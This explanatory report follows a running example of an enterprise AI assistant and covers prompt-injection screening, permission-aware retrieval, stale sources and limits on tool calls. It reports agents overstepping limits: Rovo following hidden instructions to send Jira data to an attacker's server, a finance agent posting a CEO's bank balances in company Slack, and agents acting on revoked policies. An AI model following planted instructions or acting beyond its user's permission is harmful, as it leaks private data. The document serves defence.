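Clearer instructions from the user also help. In another of their tests, a colleague's email asked for a permitted internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that external messages needed approval. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. No attacker was involved, so the models had failed to work out how far the user's permission extended.

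### The case for screening

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. An attacker who sends the same text to thousands of companies may never learn which defence stopped it. PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero, but the model also completed far fewer tasks. Newer detectors avoid most of that loss. Even the adaptive search needed a median of 46 queries to beat PIGuard, compared with 13 without a defence.

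If an attacker makes those extra attempts by emailing Ana's company, a security team that reviews the flagged messages can learn whom the attacker is targeting before any attack succeeds. The team gets no such warning if the attacker practises on a private copy of the same open detector.

The assistant can also raise alerts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama 3.3 to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to report anything suspicious. It obeyed none of the instructions to send mail and flagged 89.8% of the injections. Meta SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injection, also sent nothing but flagged only 54.6%. A company that relies on such reports should therefore test both whether its model resists attacks and whether it reports them.

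The software doesn't have to block text that the screen flags. If the screen flags the hotel's email, the software could still let the assistant read the price but withhold the mail tool until Ana confirms. A false alarm would then require one click from her instead of stopping the whole task. Liu recommends estimating how often false alarms would happen by running the detector on the assistant's own tool results and counting the tasks it would interrupt.

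## Where should a user's access rights be enforced?

Screening works poorly on claims that the software cannot verify, but the software can look up whether Ana may open a file. The later it checks, the more the model has already read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, notes that permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has the text.

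Barking Iguana's *Preventing Data Exfiltration Through an LLM* describes an example company that relies on the model to enforce access rights. Its assistant searches HR and finance documents through one account that can read all of them, and its standing instructions tell the model not to reveal anything the user isn't authorised to see. The model therefore decides on every request what the user may see, and there is no record of the decision. Barking Iguana argues that the usual leak involves no attack, because a curious employee can get the information just by asking for it.

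### Four places for the check

Ana's assistant searches by meaning. The software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When Ana asks a question, an index lets the software find the vectors closest to the vector for her question without checking all of them. A vector doesn't record who may read the passage, so the software has to store that separately.

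One option is to build a separate index for each role, such as payroll or sales, and search only the indexes for the user's roles. The model receives nothing from the other indexes. But if the software gives the user the wrong role, they can search everything in that role's index.

With a single shared index, the search can skip passages Ana may not open, so the model again reads only permitted text. A wrong label exposes one document, but a search sent without a filter could expose the whole collection. Amazon's managed knowledge base guards against this. According to Barking Iguana, a source with permission checks switched on returns nothing if the application doesn't identify the user, and it never returns a document that has no list of readers.

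The software can also search the whole index, take the ten closest passages and discard those Ana may not open. If it does this before building the context, the model still reads only permitted text, but the restricted passages have passed through the application and may be in its logs. Other features can bypass the check. Curiosity, which sells such a system, warns in *Permission-aware retrieval* that a message like "0 results, 3 hidden" tells the user that three documents exist.

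Redaction lets the model read everything, then removes restricted material from the answer. In Curiosity's example, an employee asks for a summary of a reorganisation and the search retrieves a restricted planning document. The software removes the link to that document, but the summary still mentions the two jobs being cut. Like any other output filter, redaction can miss restricted information that the model has reworded.

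| Place | What the model has read | What a mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Documents for the user's roles | Everything in an index, if the software picks the wrong one |
| Filter during search | Documents the user may open | A mislabelled document, or the whole collection if the filter is missing |
| Filter on search results | Documents the user may open, if the check runs before the context is built | The same, plus anything reached by a route that skips the check |
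| Redaction of the answer | Everything the search found | Any restricted fact the redactor fails to recognise |

The index and the logs need their own protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that software can turn a vector back into most of its original text, so anyone who can read the index directly can read the documents. Logs of the model's inputs and outputs contain the same material. In Amazon's system, masking a card number in the conversation leaves the original number in the log.

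### What a late filter does to Ana's results

Suppose Ana may read 20% of the company's documents, and the software filters ten results after the search. If each result has an independent 20% chance of being readable, two remain on average. The chance that none remains is

(1 − 0.2)^10 = 0.8^10 ≈ 10.7%,

so about one search in nine returns nothing. Only about 3% of searches leave her with five or more results. The assistant may then say that it found no policy, or answer from two passages that barely concern her question. Engineers who test with an administrator's account would never see the problem, because all ten of their results pass.

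In a similar example from Alibaba Cloud's database manual, the index search retrieves 40 candidates by default, so a filter that 10% of rows pass leaves four on average. Retrieving more results only partly solves the problem. Fetching 50 would give Ana ten on average, but about 44% of her searches would still return fewer than ten. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes a better remedy in pgvector, an add-on that gives the PostgreSQL database vector search. With this method, pgvector keeps scanning until enough results pass the filter or it reaches a set limit.

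A wider search takes longer. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost of a search as

cost = *a* log *N* + *b*λ*e* + *c*,

where *N* is the number of vectors in the index, *e* is the number of candidates the search would normally keep, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants measured on the machine. The factor λ is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. For Ana λ is 5, so a search that would normally keep 100 candidates has to keep 500. For a colleague who may read 1% of the documents, it would have to keep 10,000.

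The independence assumption is often wrong for access rights, because the subject of a company document often determines who may read it. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, found that in their film data, the share of records that passed a filter was about the same on average among the records closest to each query as among all records, since a film's rating has little to do with its plot. In a company, Ana may be able to open nearly everything close to a question about hotels, but if she asks when pay reviews take place, most of the closest passages will be confidential HR records. If she can read only 5% of them, the chance that a search returning ten passages leaves her with none rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%, even if a page open to all staff answers her question.

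### Filtering during the search

HNSW, a widely used index, links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one point and follows the links towards the question, keeping a list of the best candidates. A filter that runs during the search checks Ana's permissions before adding a passage to that list. Restricted passages don't take up any of her ten places, so the search can continue past them to the page on pay reviews.

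Amanbayev and colleagues measured less than a millisecond to work out which records passed a filter, even in their largest collections. Most of the work is in following the links between records, because the search has to pass through restricted records to reach permitted ones. If few records are permitted, it may stop too early. They tested three widely used search systems, FAISS, Milvus and pgvector, and measured recall, the share of the truly closest permitted records that a search finds. Recall generally fell as the filters became stricter, whether the system filtered during the search or afterwards. Filtering during the search avoids the problem that left Ana with two results, but it can still miss a relevant document.

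Milvus kept its recall best, partly because it can stop following the links and compare the question with every permitted record. That exact search misses nothing, and it is fast when a user is allowed to read only a small part of the collection. Pgvector often used the approximate index even when an exact search would have found everything in about the same time. A company that uses pgvector should therefore check which method the database uses for users with few permissions.

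The fastest method depends on how much the user may read. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) recommends exact search when few items pass the filter, filtering during or after the search when most do, and an index designed around the filter for cases in between. *PipeANN-Filter* (2026) found that, on collections stored on solid-state drives, filtering during the search was faster than filtering before or after it when a moderate share of items passed. Milvus, which always listed every matching item first, never reached 150 searches a second in those tests.

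### The price of separate indexes

If each role has its own index, containing only what that role may read, searches need no filter and are fast. But the company has to store a document once for every role that may open it. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) measured the extra storage in *HoneyBee*, using a million rows of Wikipedia text, 100 roles and 1,000 simulated users. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a shared index, and one for every combination of roles that some user held took up to 408 times the storage of a shared index.

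HoneyBee copies some documents into extra indexes and filters the rest. When permissions followed a company hierarchy, it answered up to six times faster than a shared index filtered after the search, and used 1.4 times as much storage. Both methods found 95% of the correct results. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, the speedup fell to 1.3 times and HoneyBee used 1.9 times as much storage. In a test where users held up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the documents on average, even a separate index for every role was hardly faster than filtering after the search. Ana, who can read 20% of the documents, would probably notice little difference.

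Han and colleagues divide the documents more finely, by the exact set of roles that may read each one. Within the same storage limits, their design answered queries from single-role users roughly 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee. They also found that a shared index with a late filter is more efficient for users who may read most of the collection. Divided indexes are also easier to change, because removing a role's documents from one large graph can break its links and force a complete rebuild.

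For Ana's company, a filter during the search is the best default. A separate index makes sense for a small collection with few readers, such as payroll, because a missing filter in another index can't expose it. The software can also check the user's access to the ten final passages in the systems they came from, which takes only ten queries and catches permissions that have changed since the index copied them.

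### Whose rights does the assistant use?

All of these checks depend on identifying the user correctly. Amazon's filter, for example, matches documents to the email address the application supplies but doesn't verify that address. So the application has to take Ana's identity from her sign-in, never from anything the model writes.

The same applies to tools. Many assistants call other systems through a service account, an identity that belongs to the program and has enough access for all its users. Suppose Ana asks for the sales team's expenses, which she doesn't have permission to see. The model passes "sales" to the expense tool, the tool logs in with the service account, and the expense system returns the figures because that account is allowed to read every team's expenses.

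This makes the expense tool a confused deputy, because it checks its own permissions instead of Ana's. This can happen without any malfunction. The expense system correctly recognised the service account, and the model passed on exactly what Ana requested.

Barking Iguana's rule is that a value supplied by the model must never decide access. The tool should look up Ana's team from her identity and either ignore the team name in the request or use it only to choose among teams she may see. If the expense system has its own permissions, the assistant can act with Ana's rights, which is called delegated identity. A standard called token exchange makes this possible. When Ana signs in, the software receives a token, a digital pass that identifies her. It exchanges this for another token that works only with the expense system and names both Ana and the assistant. The expense system then applies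 the same rules as if Ana had logged in herself, and its records can show that the assistant acted for her.

Delegated identity takes more work than a service account, and not every task can use it. The program that builds the index, for example, needs access to every document. The company can keep that program separate from the model and prevent the program from answering questions.

Delegation doesn't prevent every confused-deputy attack. If a stranger's email hijacks the assistant while it acts for Ana, the stranger gains the use of her rights. The stranger can read at most what Ana can read, which is far less than the service account could reach. If Ana is an executive or an administrator, that may still be most of the company's secrets.

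### Files shared too widely

Permission-aware retrieval makes every search follow the user's access rights, even when those rights were set incorrectly. Ana could open the salary spreadsheet in her budget answer because someone had shared it with the whole company. Before the company had the assistant, she would have had to know the file existed and look for it, but now an ordinary question about the budget can retrieve it.

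Slack's assistant had a related problem in 2024. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that the assistant drew on messages from public channels the user had never joined. Slack replied that its access rules let every member of a workspace search those channels. Under the same rules, an attacker could also plant instructions in a public channel the victim had never seen.

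The real fix for oversharing is to correct the permissions, but a large company may have years of careless sharing to review. In the meantime, it can hide the riskiest places from the assistant. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Employees who could already open the files still can. The company can quickly test for oversharing by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking the assistant about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases.

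Companies can also label individual documents and emails to keep an assistant from using them. Microsoft lets an administrator exclude items with a chosen sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", from Copilot. Copilot should not read the content of these items, though they may still appear among an answer's citations. This rule is separate from the user's access rights, so a user may be allowed to open a confidential email that Copilot is not allowed to use.

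That rule failed in early 2026. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential. In a 3 February advisory quoted by Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. It is unclear whether the fault had existed from the start or came with a later change.

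ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Users had written the affected emails themselves, so the fault was much less serious than a leak between employees. Still, companies had relied on the label to keep that text away from the model. Office 365 for IT Pros argues that Sent Items was an obvious folder to test. A company can test this itself by putting a labelled message with an invented project name in every folder and asking the assistant about the project.

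### When an attacker borrows the user's rights

Rovo is Atlassian's AI agent for products including the task tracker Jira and the document store Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo that broke no access rule. The victim uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the task required. The hidden instructions then made it append what it had found to a web address and open that address with its web page reader. The attacker's server recorded the tickets and documents. When the victim returned to the chat, it showed only sensible suggestions for the tickets.

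According to PromptArmor, the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket, and the attack could take any data Rovo could reach, including data from other connected services. Rovo did not ask for approval. The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting removed the search but left the tool that opens pages. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

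A perfect permission filter would not have helped here, because the victim was allowed to read every document that the attacker received. Giving the assistant fewer rights than its user would have reduced the loss, since organising one project's tickets requires access to that project, not to all of Confluence.

### An agent with too many connections

A personal AI agent posted the bank balances of Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, to his colleagues, with no attacker involved. Mac described the incident to Business Insider, and Heaton (2026) summarises it in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*. Mac had set up the agent as a "CFO" to write a monthly report on his finances. He gave it read-only access to his accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report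 in his company's Slack, in a channel called "Exec-team". His head of product saw the balance, the savings and the month's largest expenses, and thought Mac had meant to post the company's figures.

Mac had connected Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, identifies the product as Grok Bot and reports that the agents shared one cloud computer. Flavio Copes' *A deep dive into Grok Bot* explains that each user gets one such computer, and all of that user's bots can use its files and browser sessions. Read-only access protected Mac's money, but with shared connections it could not protect his privacy. Checking his permissions would not have stopped the leak, because he was allowed both to read his balances and to post in the channel. If each agent had had its own connections, the finance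 agent could not have reached Slack.

Shared credentials also help attackers. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly that some users of OpenClaw, another personal agent, had left its control page open to the internet. An outsider could use the page to read a configuration file containing every credential the agent used, which can include those for a person's email, calendar and work accounts.

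Ana could create the same risk for her employer by connecting a personal agent to her work mailbox. Heaton notes that Microsoft 365 lets any user approve an app's request to read their mail by default. An administrator can restrict users to approving low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers, and send other requests to a named person for approval. Heaton advises against blocking every assistant, because employees would then forward work email to private accounts, where the company's access rules no longer apply.

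## What if the retrieved material is out of date or incomplete?

An assistant can respect every access right and still mislead Ana, because a page she is allowed to open can be out of date. If it quotes the wiki's old Lisbon hotel limit of €140 and links to the page, its quote and citation are accurate. But the limit is now €120, so the answer is wrong, and Ana may have to pay €20 a night herself.

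A check that compares an answer with its retrieved sources will pass an answer that matches them, even if the sources are out of date or incomplete. *WinSyn* (2026), which presents a system for testing companies' question-answering tools, includes one such check. According to its instructions, the check "measures grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness against the reference".

An expired page is one of six problems that can produce a bad answer with nothing suspicious in its wording:

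| What has gone wrong | What Ana gets | What the software would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A newer rule has replaced the one retrieved | The old hotel limit, with a correct link | That the page has expired |
| Two versions disagree | One of the two limits, or both | Which one applies to her |
| The search missed the passage she needs | A guess based on other cities | That the passage is missing |
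| Someone deleted the file, but the index kept a copy | A summary of a withdrawn draft | That the original is gone |
| The assistant reused a saved answer | Last month's limit | What has changed since |
| Ana has lost the right to read the file | An accurate answer she should no longer get | Her rights at this moment |

The answer contains none of the facts in the last column, so a filter that reads only the answer cannot detect any of the six.

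### How much harm one outdated passage does

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measures how outdated text affects models' answers. The team compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, then generated a question about each change, with the current and old answers. They tested models on 10,000 of these questions, giving them the current date, the date each document last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. They counted an answer as harmful if it was wrong or misleading, but not if the model said it didn't know.

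The table compares two sets of seven passages, each including one with the current answer. In the first set, the other six are on a similar subject but don't answer the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of those six.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
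| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

One old passage more than tripled the rate of harmful answers for all three models, even though the right answer was also in the context. Putting the newest passages first raised the largest model's share of correct answers to 86.2% but cut Qwen's to 37.9%, so a company has to test the passage order on its own model.

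Those models date from 2024, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, has the same weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

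The models' instructions made a difference too: an outdated document overturned more correct answers when the models were told to follow it. It overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when they had no instruction to trust it, and 66% and 75% when the researchers told them to follow it. Companies often give grounded assistants that kind of instruction to stop them from inventing things. Ana's assistant is also in a worse position than these models. Its training included nothing about her company's hotel limits, so it has no correct answer to compare with the wiki.

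### Two versions and no way to choose

If the finance team's notice is also in the index, the search may find both limits. Their ranking doesn't reflect which is current, because it is based on how close each passage's meaning is to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline.

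In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond when retrieved sources differ. They gathered 458 questions with Google search results, and expert annotators classified how the sources differed. The right response depends on the kind of difference. If some sources are outdated, the model should give the newest figure. If experts disagree, it should describe the debate. If the sources cover different parts of the question, it should combine them.

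With an ordinary prompt, the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of the models' factual sentences, but only 59% to 68% of the answers handled the disagreement as expected. A check for support would therefore have passed many answers that misrepresented the state of the evidence. The models did worst on conflicting opinions, where the best model gave a suitable answer in 36% of cases, compared with 74% of cases involving outdated or false information.

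When the researchers told the models what kind of disagreement they faced, the share of suitable answers rose by 24 percentage points on average. Models can evidently handle conflicts better than they usually do, but they have trouble recognising which kind they face. In Ana's case, the two limits could be an old one and a new one, or one for managers and one for everybody else. A note on the newer page that it replaces the older one would make clear which limit applies.

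### When the right passage is missing

Suppose the search finds hotel limits for Porto and Madrid but nothing for Lisbon. The assistant should say so, but models often answer anyway. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this by sorting questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a definite answer.

Retrieval made the models less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents, but only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of the drop is welcome, because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

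A second model can check whether the context is sufficient before the assistant answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same judgement as human labellers in 93% of 115 difficult examples. This check is useful for finding missing passages, but it doesn't detect outdated ones, because Joren and colleagues define context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer and explicitly allow that answer to be incorrect.

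The old wiki page on its own therefore counts as sufficient, and the check would let the assistant proceed with the wrong limit. If the search also finds the finance team's notice, the two limits contradict each other. Unless something shows which one applies, the context is then insufficient, and the check would stop the assistant even though the search found the correct limit.

### Deleted files and withdrawn rights

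An index is a copy, so changes to the original take time to reach it. Microsoft describes two ways to refresh the index for Copilot's connectors, which bring in material from outside systems such as Confluence. A full crawl reads the whole source, removes deleted items and updates permissions. An incremental crawl reads only the items that have changed and leaves deleted ones in the index. By default, a full crawl runs every 24 hours, according to Microsoft. If the legal department deletes a draft contract at ten in the morning and the next full crawl starts at midnight, the assistant can quote the draft for another 14 hours.

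Permissions used to have the same delay. In *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), Microsoft announced more frequent updates and planned general release for July 2026. It had marked the change as launched by October. Some delay can remain. The document management software maker Therefore warns in its help page *Copilot Connector Permissions* that most permission changes need three to six hours to take effect.

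The effect of such a delay is easy to calculate. Suppose the software copies permissions every 24 hours, and managers withdraw access 40 times a day at evenly spread times. A right withdrawn just after a copy stays open for almost 24 hours, and one withdrawn just before the next copy closes almost at once. The average is 12 hours, or half a day. The average number of withdrawn rights still open is

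40 per day × 0.5 days = 20.

The number rises from zero just after each copy to 40 just before the next. Copying permissions every hour would cut the average wait to half an hour and the average number open to about 0.8. If every change took 4.5 hours, the middle of Therefore's range, an average of 7.5 would be open.

Most of these 20 open rights will expire unused and so leak nothing. The danger depends partly on how fast someone can use them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) describes exposure as growing with *v* × TTL, where *v* is the number of actions an agent takes in a given time and TTL (time to live) is how long the stored permission lasts. In 12 hours, an employee who opens 10 files an hour could open 120, while an agent that reads 1,000 an hour could read 12,000. The paper proposes letting a permission expire after a set number of actions, so that a faster agent can't do more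 with it.

### Answers saved for reuse

An assistant may save its answers to common questions and reuse them, because this is faster and cheaper than running the model again. If it saved "€140" on Monday and the finance team corrects the wiki on Tuesday, Ana can still get the old limit on Wednesday, even if the index is up to date. Saved answers can also expose restricted information. An answer written for the payroll manager may contain salaries, and if the software gives it to Ana, no search takes place, so the permission filter never runs.

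The software therefore has to save, along with the text, a list of the documents behind the answer and their versions, so that it can check whether Ana may read all of them and whether any has changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) explains why one check can't replace the other. It examines software that stores approvals for an agent's actions and carries out those actions later. A version that checked only whether anyone had withdrawn the approval passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which another session had changed the data in the meantime.

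### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may have to pay for its assistant's wrong answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a dispute over a chatbot answer that contradicted the airline's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said a traveller could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

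The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada cited this in its defence, and also argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care over a statement and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

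Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not show whether an outdated source caused the error. It is also a small claims decision about a customer, and different rules could apply to a dispute between Ana and her employer. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to an expired source, and it suggests that a correct link under a wrong answer is a weak defence.

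### Validity dates

Favouring newer documents can reduce outdated results, but it can also hide old documents that are still correct. Ouyang and colleagues tested a search that ranked documents lower as they aged. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with the current document in the top five also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%.

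The date a document was last changed is also a poor guide to whether its contents still apply. If someone corrects a spelling mistake on the wiki's hotel page in June, the page will look newer than the finance team's notice from the spring. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that combined relevance with date. When the dates were accurate, the share of answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

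An explicit end date works much better than an ordinary date. In another experiment, the researchers gave models the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and expired the second. Ordinary dates made little difference to the answers. When the text stated when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

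Somebody has to supply that date, and whoever writes a hotel policy seldom knows when it will be replaced. A company can use a review date instead, after which the page counts as unconfirmed until its owner approves it again. This takes staff time every year, and pages whose owners have left will drop out of the assistant's answers even if they are correct.

### Marking what has been replaced

When the finance team publishes a new limit, it can mark the old page as replaced, but the mark helps only if the search acts on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, examined five systems that store facts for AI agents between sessions. They stored an old policy and its replacement in each, then had nine models make a decision that depended on the policy. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade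 it.

Two of the systems returned the old policy even though it was marked as superseded, one by default and the other after the researchers switched off its built-in filter. Both ranked it above the replacement in every scenario, and the agents took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which facts were superseded. An output filter lowered it only to 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the filter the text of the revoked policy. When the store withheld marked records, the agents never took the forbidden action.

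This is unusually direct evidence about where to put a control, because the scenarios, models and data were the same throughout. But the control depends on a correct mark showing that one policy has replaced another, and software is poor at adding such marks by itself. When the researchers supplied the two policies as ordinary text, the best system recorded the replacement in six of nine scenarios, and three systems never recorded it.

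Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictions among the retrieved records and withholds the older one. It prevented some errors that the marks had missed, but in the tests with ordinary text it withheld 22 of 132 current records. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results, and in one test it kept the revoked policy every time. The final version keeps both records when it can't establish which is older, and reports the conflict.

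Fixed rules are also faster than asking another model. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports that a rule excluding replaced facts reduced outdated answers from 15–40% to almost none. With the rule, a search took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds when a language model checked or reordered the results. Yadav's company sells the product, so the error rates need independent confirmation.

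### One authoritative source for each subject

A company can avoid many conflicts by keeping each fact in one place. The finance team could store hotel limits in its expense system, and both the wiki and the assistant could read them from there. Changing a limit there would then correct every answer, provided nobody had saved an old copy.

Keeping a single source for each subject means deciding who owns the subject and removing the other copies. Travel limits are easy to assign, but advice on dealing with a difficult supplier may be spread over years of emails. An error in the single source also reaches everyone, and there is no second version to check it against. Ana's company could start with the subjects where a wrong answer costs money or breaks a law, and let the assistant search more freely elsewhere.

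### Deletion that reaches every copy

Deleting a file should also delete its passages from the index, the answers based on it and any reports the assistant saved. If a file must be withdrawn urgently, an administrator can start a crawl at once, which Microsoft allows for its connectors. Removing deleted items requires a full crawl, which rereads the whole source. Checking for changes more often can keep the delay very short. In *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026), a program that checked an older system every two seconds added new records to the index after 0.9 seconds on average. Running the retrieval software on the same machine slowed the older system's responses under load from 3.6 to 5.5 milliseconds.

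Deleted data may remain on disk even when searches no longer return it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a vector database. Searches no longer returned them, but the team recovered all 500 vectors from the raw files. In a separate test on 98 biographies, software reconstructed 25.5% of people's names from deleted vectors. An attacker would need access to the storage or a backup, so Ana could not do this through the assistant. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a deleted record can still affect ordinary users by influencing which other documents a search finds.

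Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone deletes the record. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records, and their method could recover nothing afterward. It also works for old backups, but only if they contain no copy of the key.

### A live check before use

When the software checks Ana's access to the final passages in the systems they came from, it can also confirm that each file still exists and hasn't changed. This closes most of the gap that leaves 20 withdrawn access rights usable. The checks add a short wait to every question, and if the original system is down, the assistant has to leave out its documents.

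Microsoft's *Introducing Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026) describes connectors that keep no index and fetch data from the source in real time under the user's identity, so there is no copy to become outdated. The assistant then depends on the source's speed and search quality.

A live check can't detect that the hotel limit is out of date, because the wiki page still exists, Ana is allowed to read it and nobody has changed it. Only the finance team knows that the rule has expired, so a technical control can't replace a page owner.

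### Declining to answer

When the software can't confirm that a source is current, the assistant can refuse to use it. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that records how well supported a fact is separately from whether its source has changed. If any fact behind an answer is stale, the system refuses the query and names what it needs to check again. This is a sensible rule for software that is about to change a program or pay a claim.

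Refusing to answer whenever the retrieved context is insufficient may be too strict for ordinary questions. Joren and colleagues found that models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, so refusing them all would discard many good answers. They combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and let the developer choose how often the assistant should decline. Among the questions the models did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model.

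The assistant can also tell Ana that the wiki lists €140, that nobody has confirmed the page since last year, and that she should ask the finance team before booking. If she then asks the assistant to file a claim, the software should take the limit from the expense system and stop if it can't get it.

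## How far do limits on tools and data flow protect an assistant that acts?

Suppose a hotel emails Ana an invoice and she tells her assistant, "Pay the invoice in my email." The assistant has to find the invoice, read the amount and the account number, and transfer the money. An attacker could add an action Ana never requested by hiding an instruction in the email to forward her latest messages about pay. An attacker could also change the payment itself by replacing the hotel's account number with their own in an invoice that looks ordinary.

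Limits on tools and data flow work well against malicious instructions hidden in the content an assistant reads. Ordinary code can check a tool's name and arguments regardless of what the model has read, and in published tests such checks cut the success rate of attacks to a few per cent or zero. They do much less against false information in that content, such as a wrong account number, and the strictest designs leave many legitimate tasks unfinished.

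### The Rule of Two

The simplest limit applies before the assistant starts work. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule is broader than Willison's lethal trifecta because it covers harmful changes, such as a false payment, as well as data theft.

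Handling Ana's invoice requires all three properties, as do many useful office tasks, so the rule calls for her company to supervise the payment but doesn't specify how. The company could use one session to read the email and another to make the payment, but the account number would still have to pass between them. The rule also addresses attacks more than accidents. It would probably have allowed the finance agent that posted Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack, since no hostile text was involved.

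### A rule for every tool call

A finer limit checks each action as the assistant proposes it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an assistant and its tools. Each of its rules names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule. Ana's payment would go as follows:

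1. A language model reads Ana's request and the list of tools, but no email, and writes the first policy. It allows a search of her mailbox for invoices and nothing else.
2. The assistant finds the hotel's email. The policy-writing model proposes a new policy that also allows one transfer of €412 to the account in the email.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.
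4. The solver finds the transfer, so the new policy needs approval. Once Ana approves it, the assistant can pay.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, the software applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The assistant therefore needs approval to gain permissions but not to lose them. The hidden line might lead the policy-writing model to propose the mail tool, but the solver would detect the addition and the software would request approval. A company can also set permanent rules that task-specific policies can't override, such as a ban on transfers above €500.

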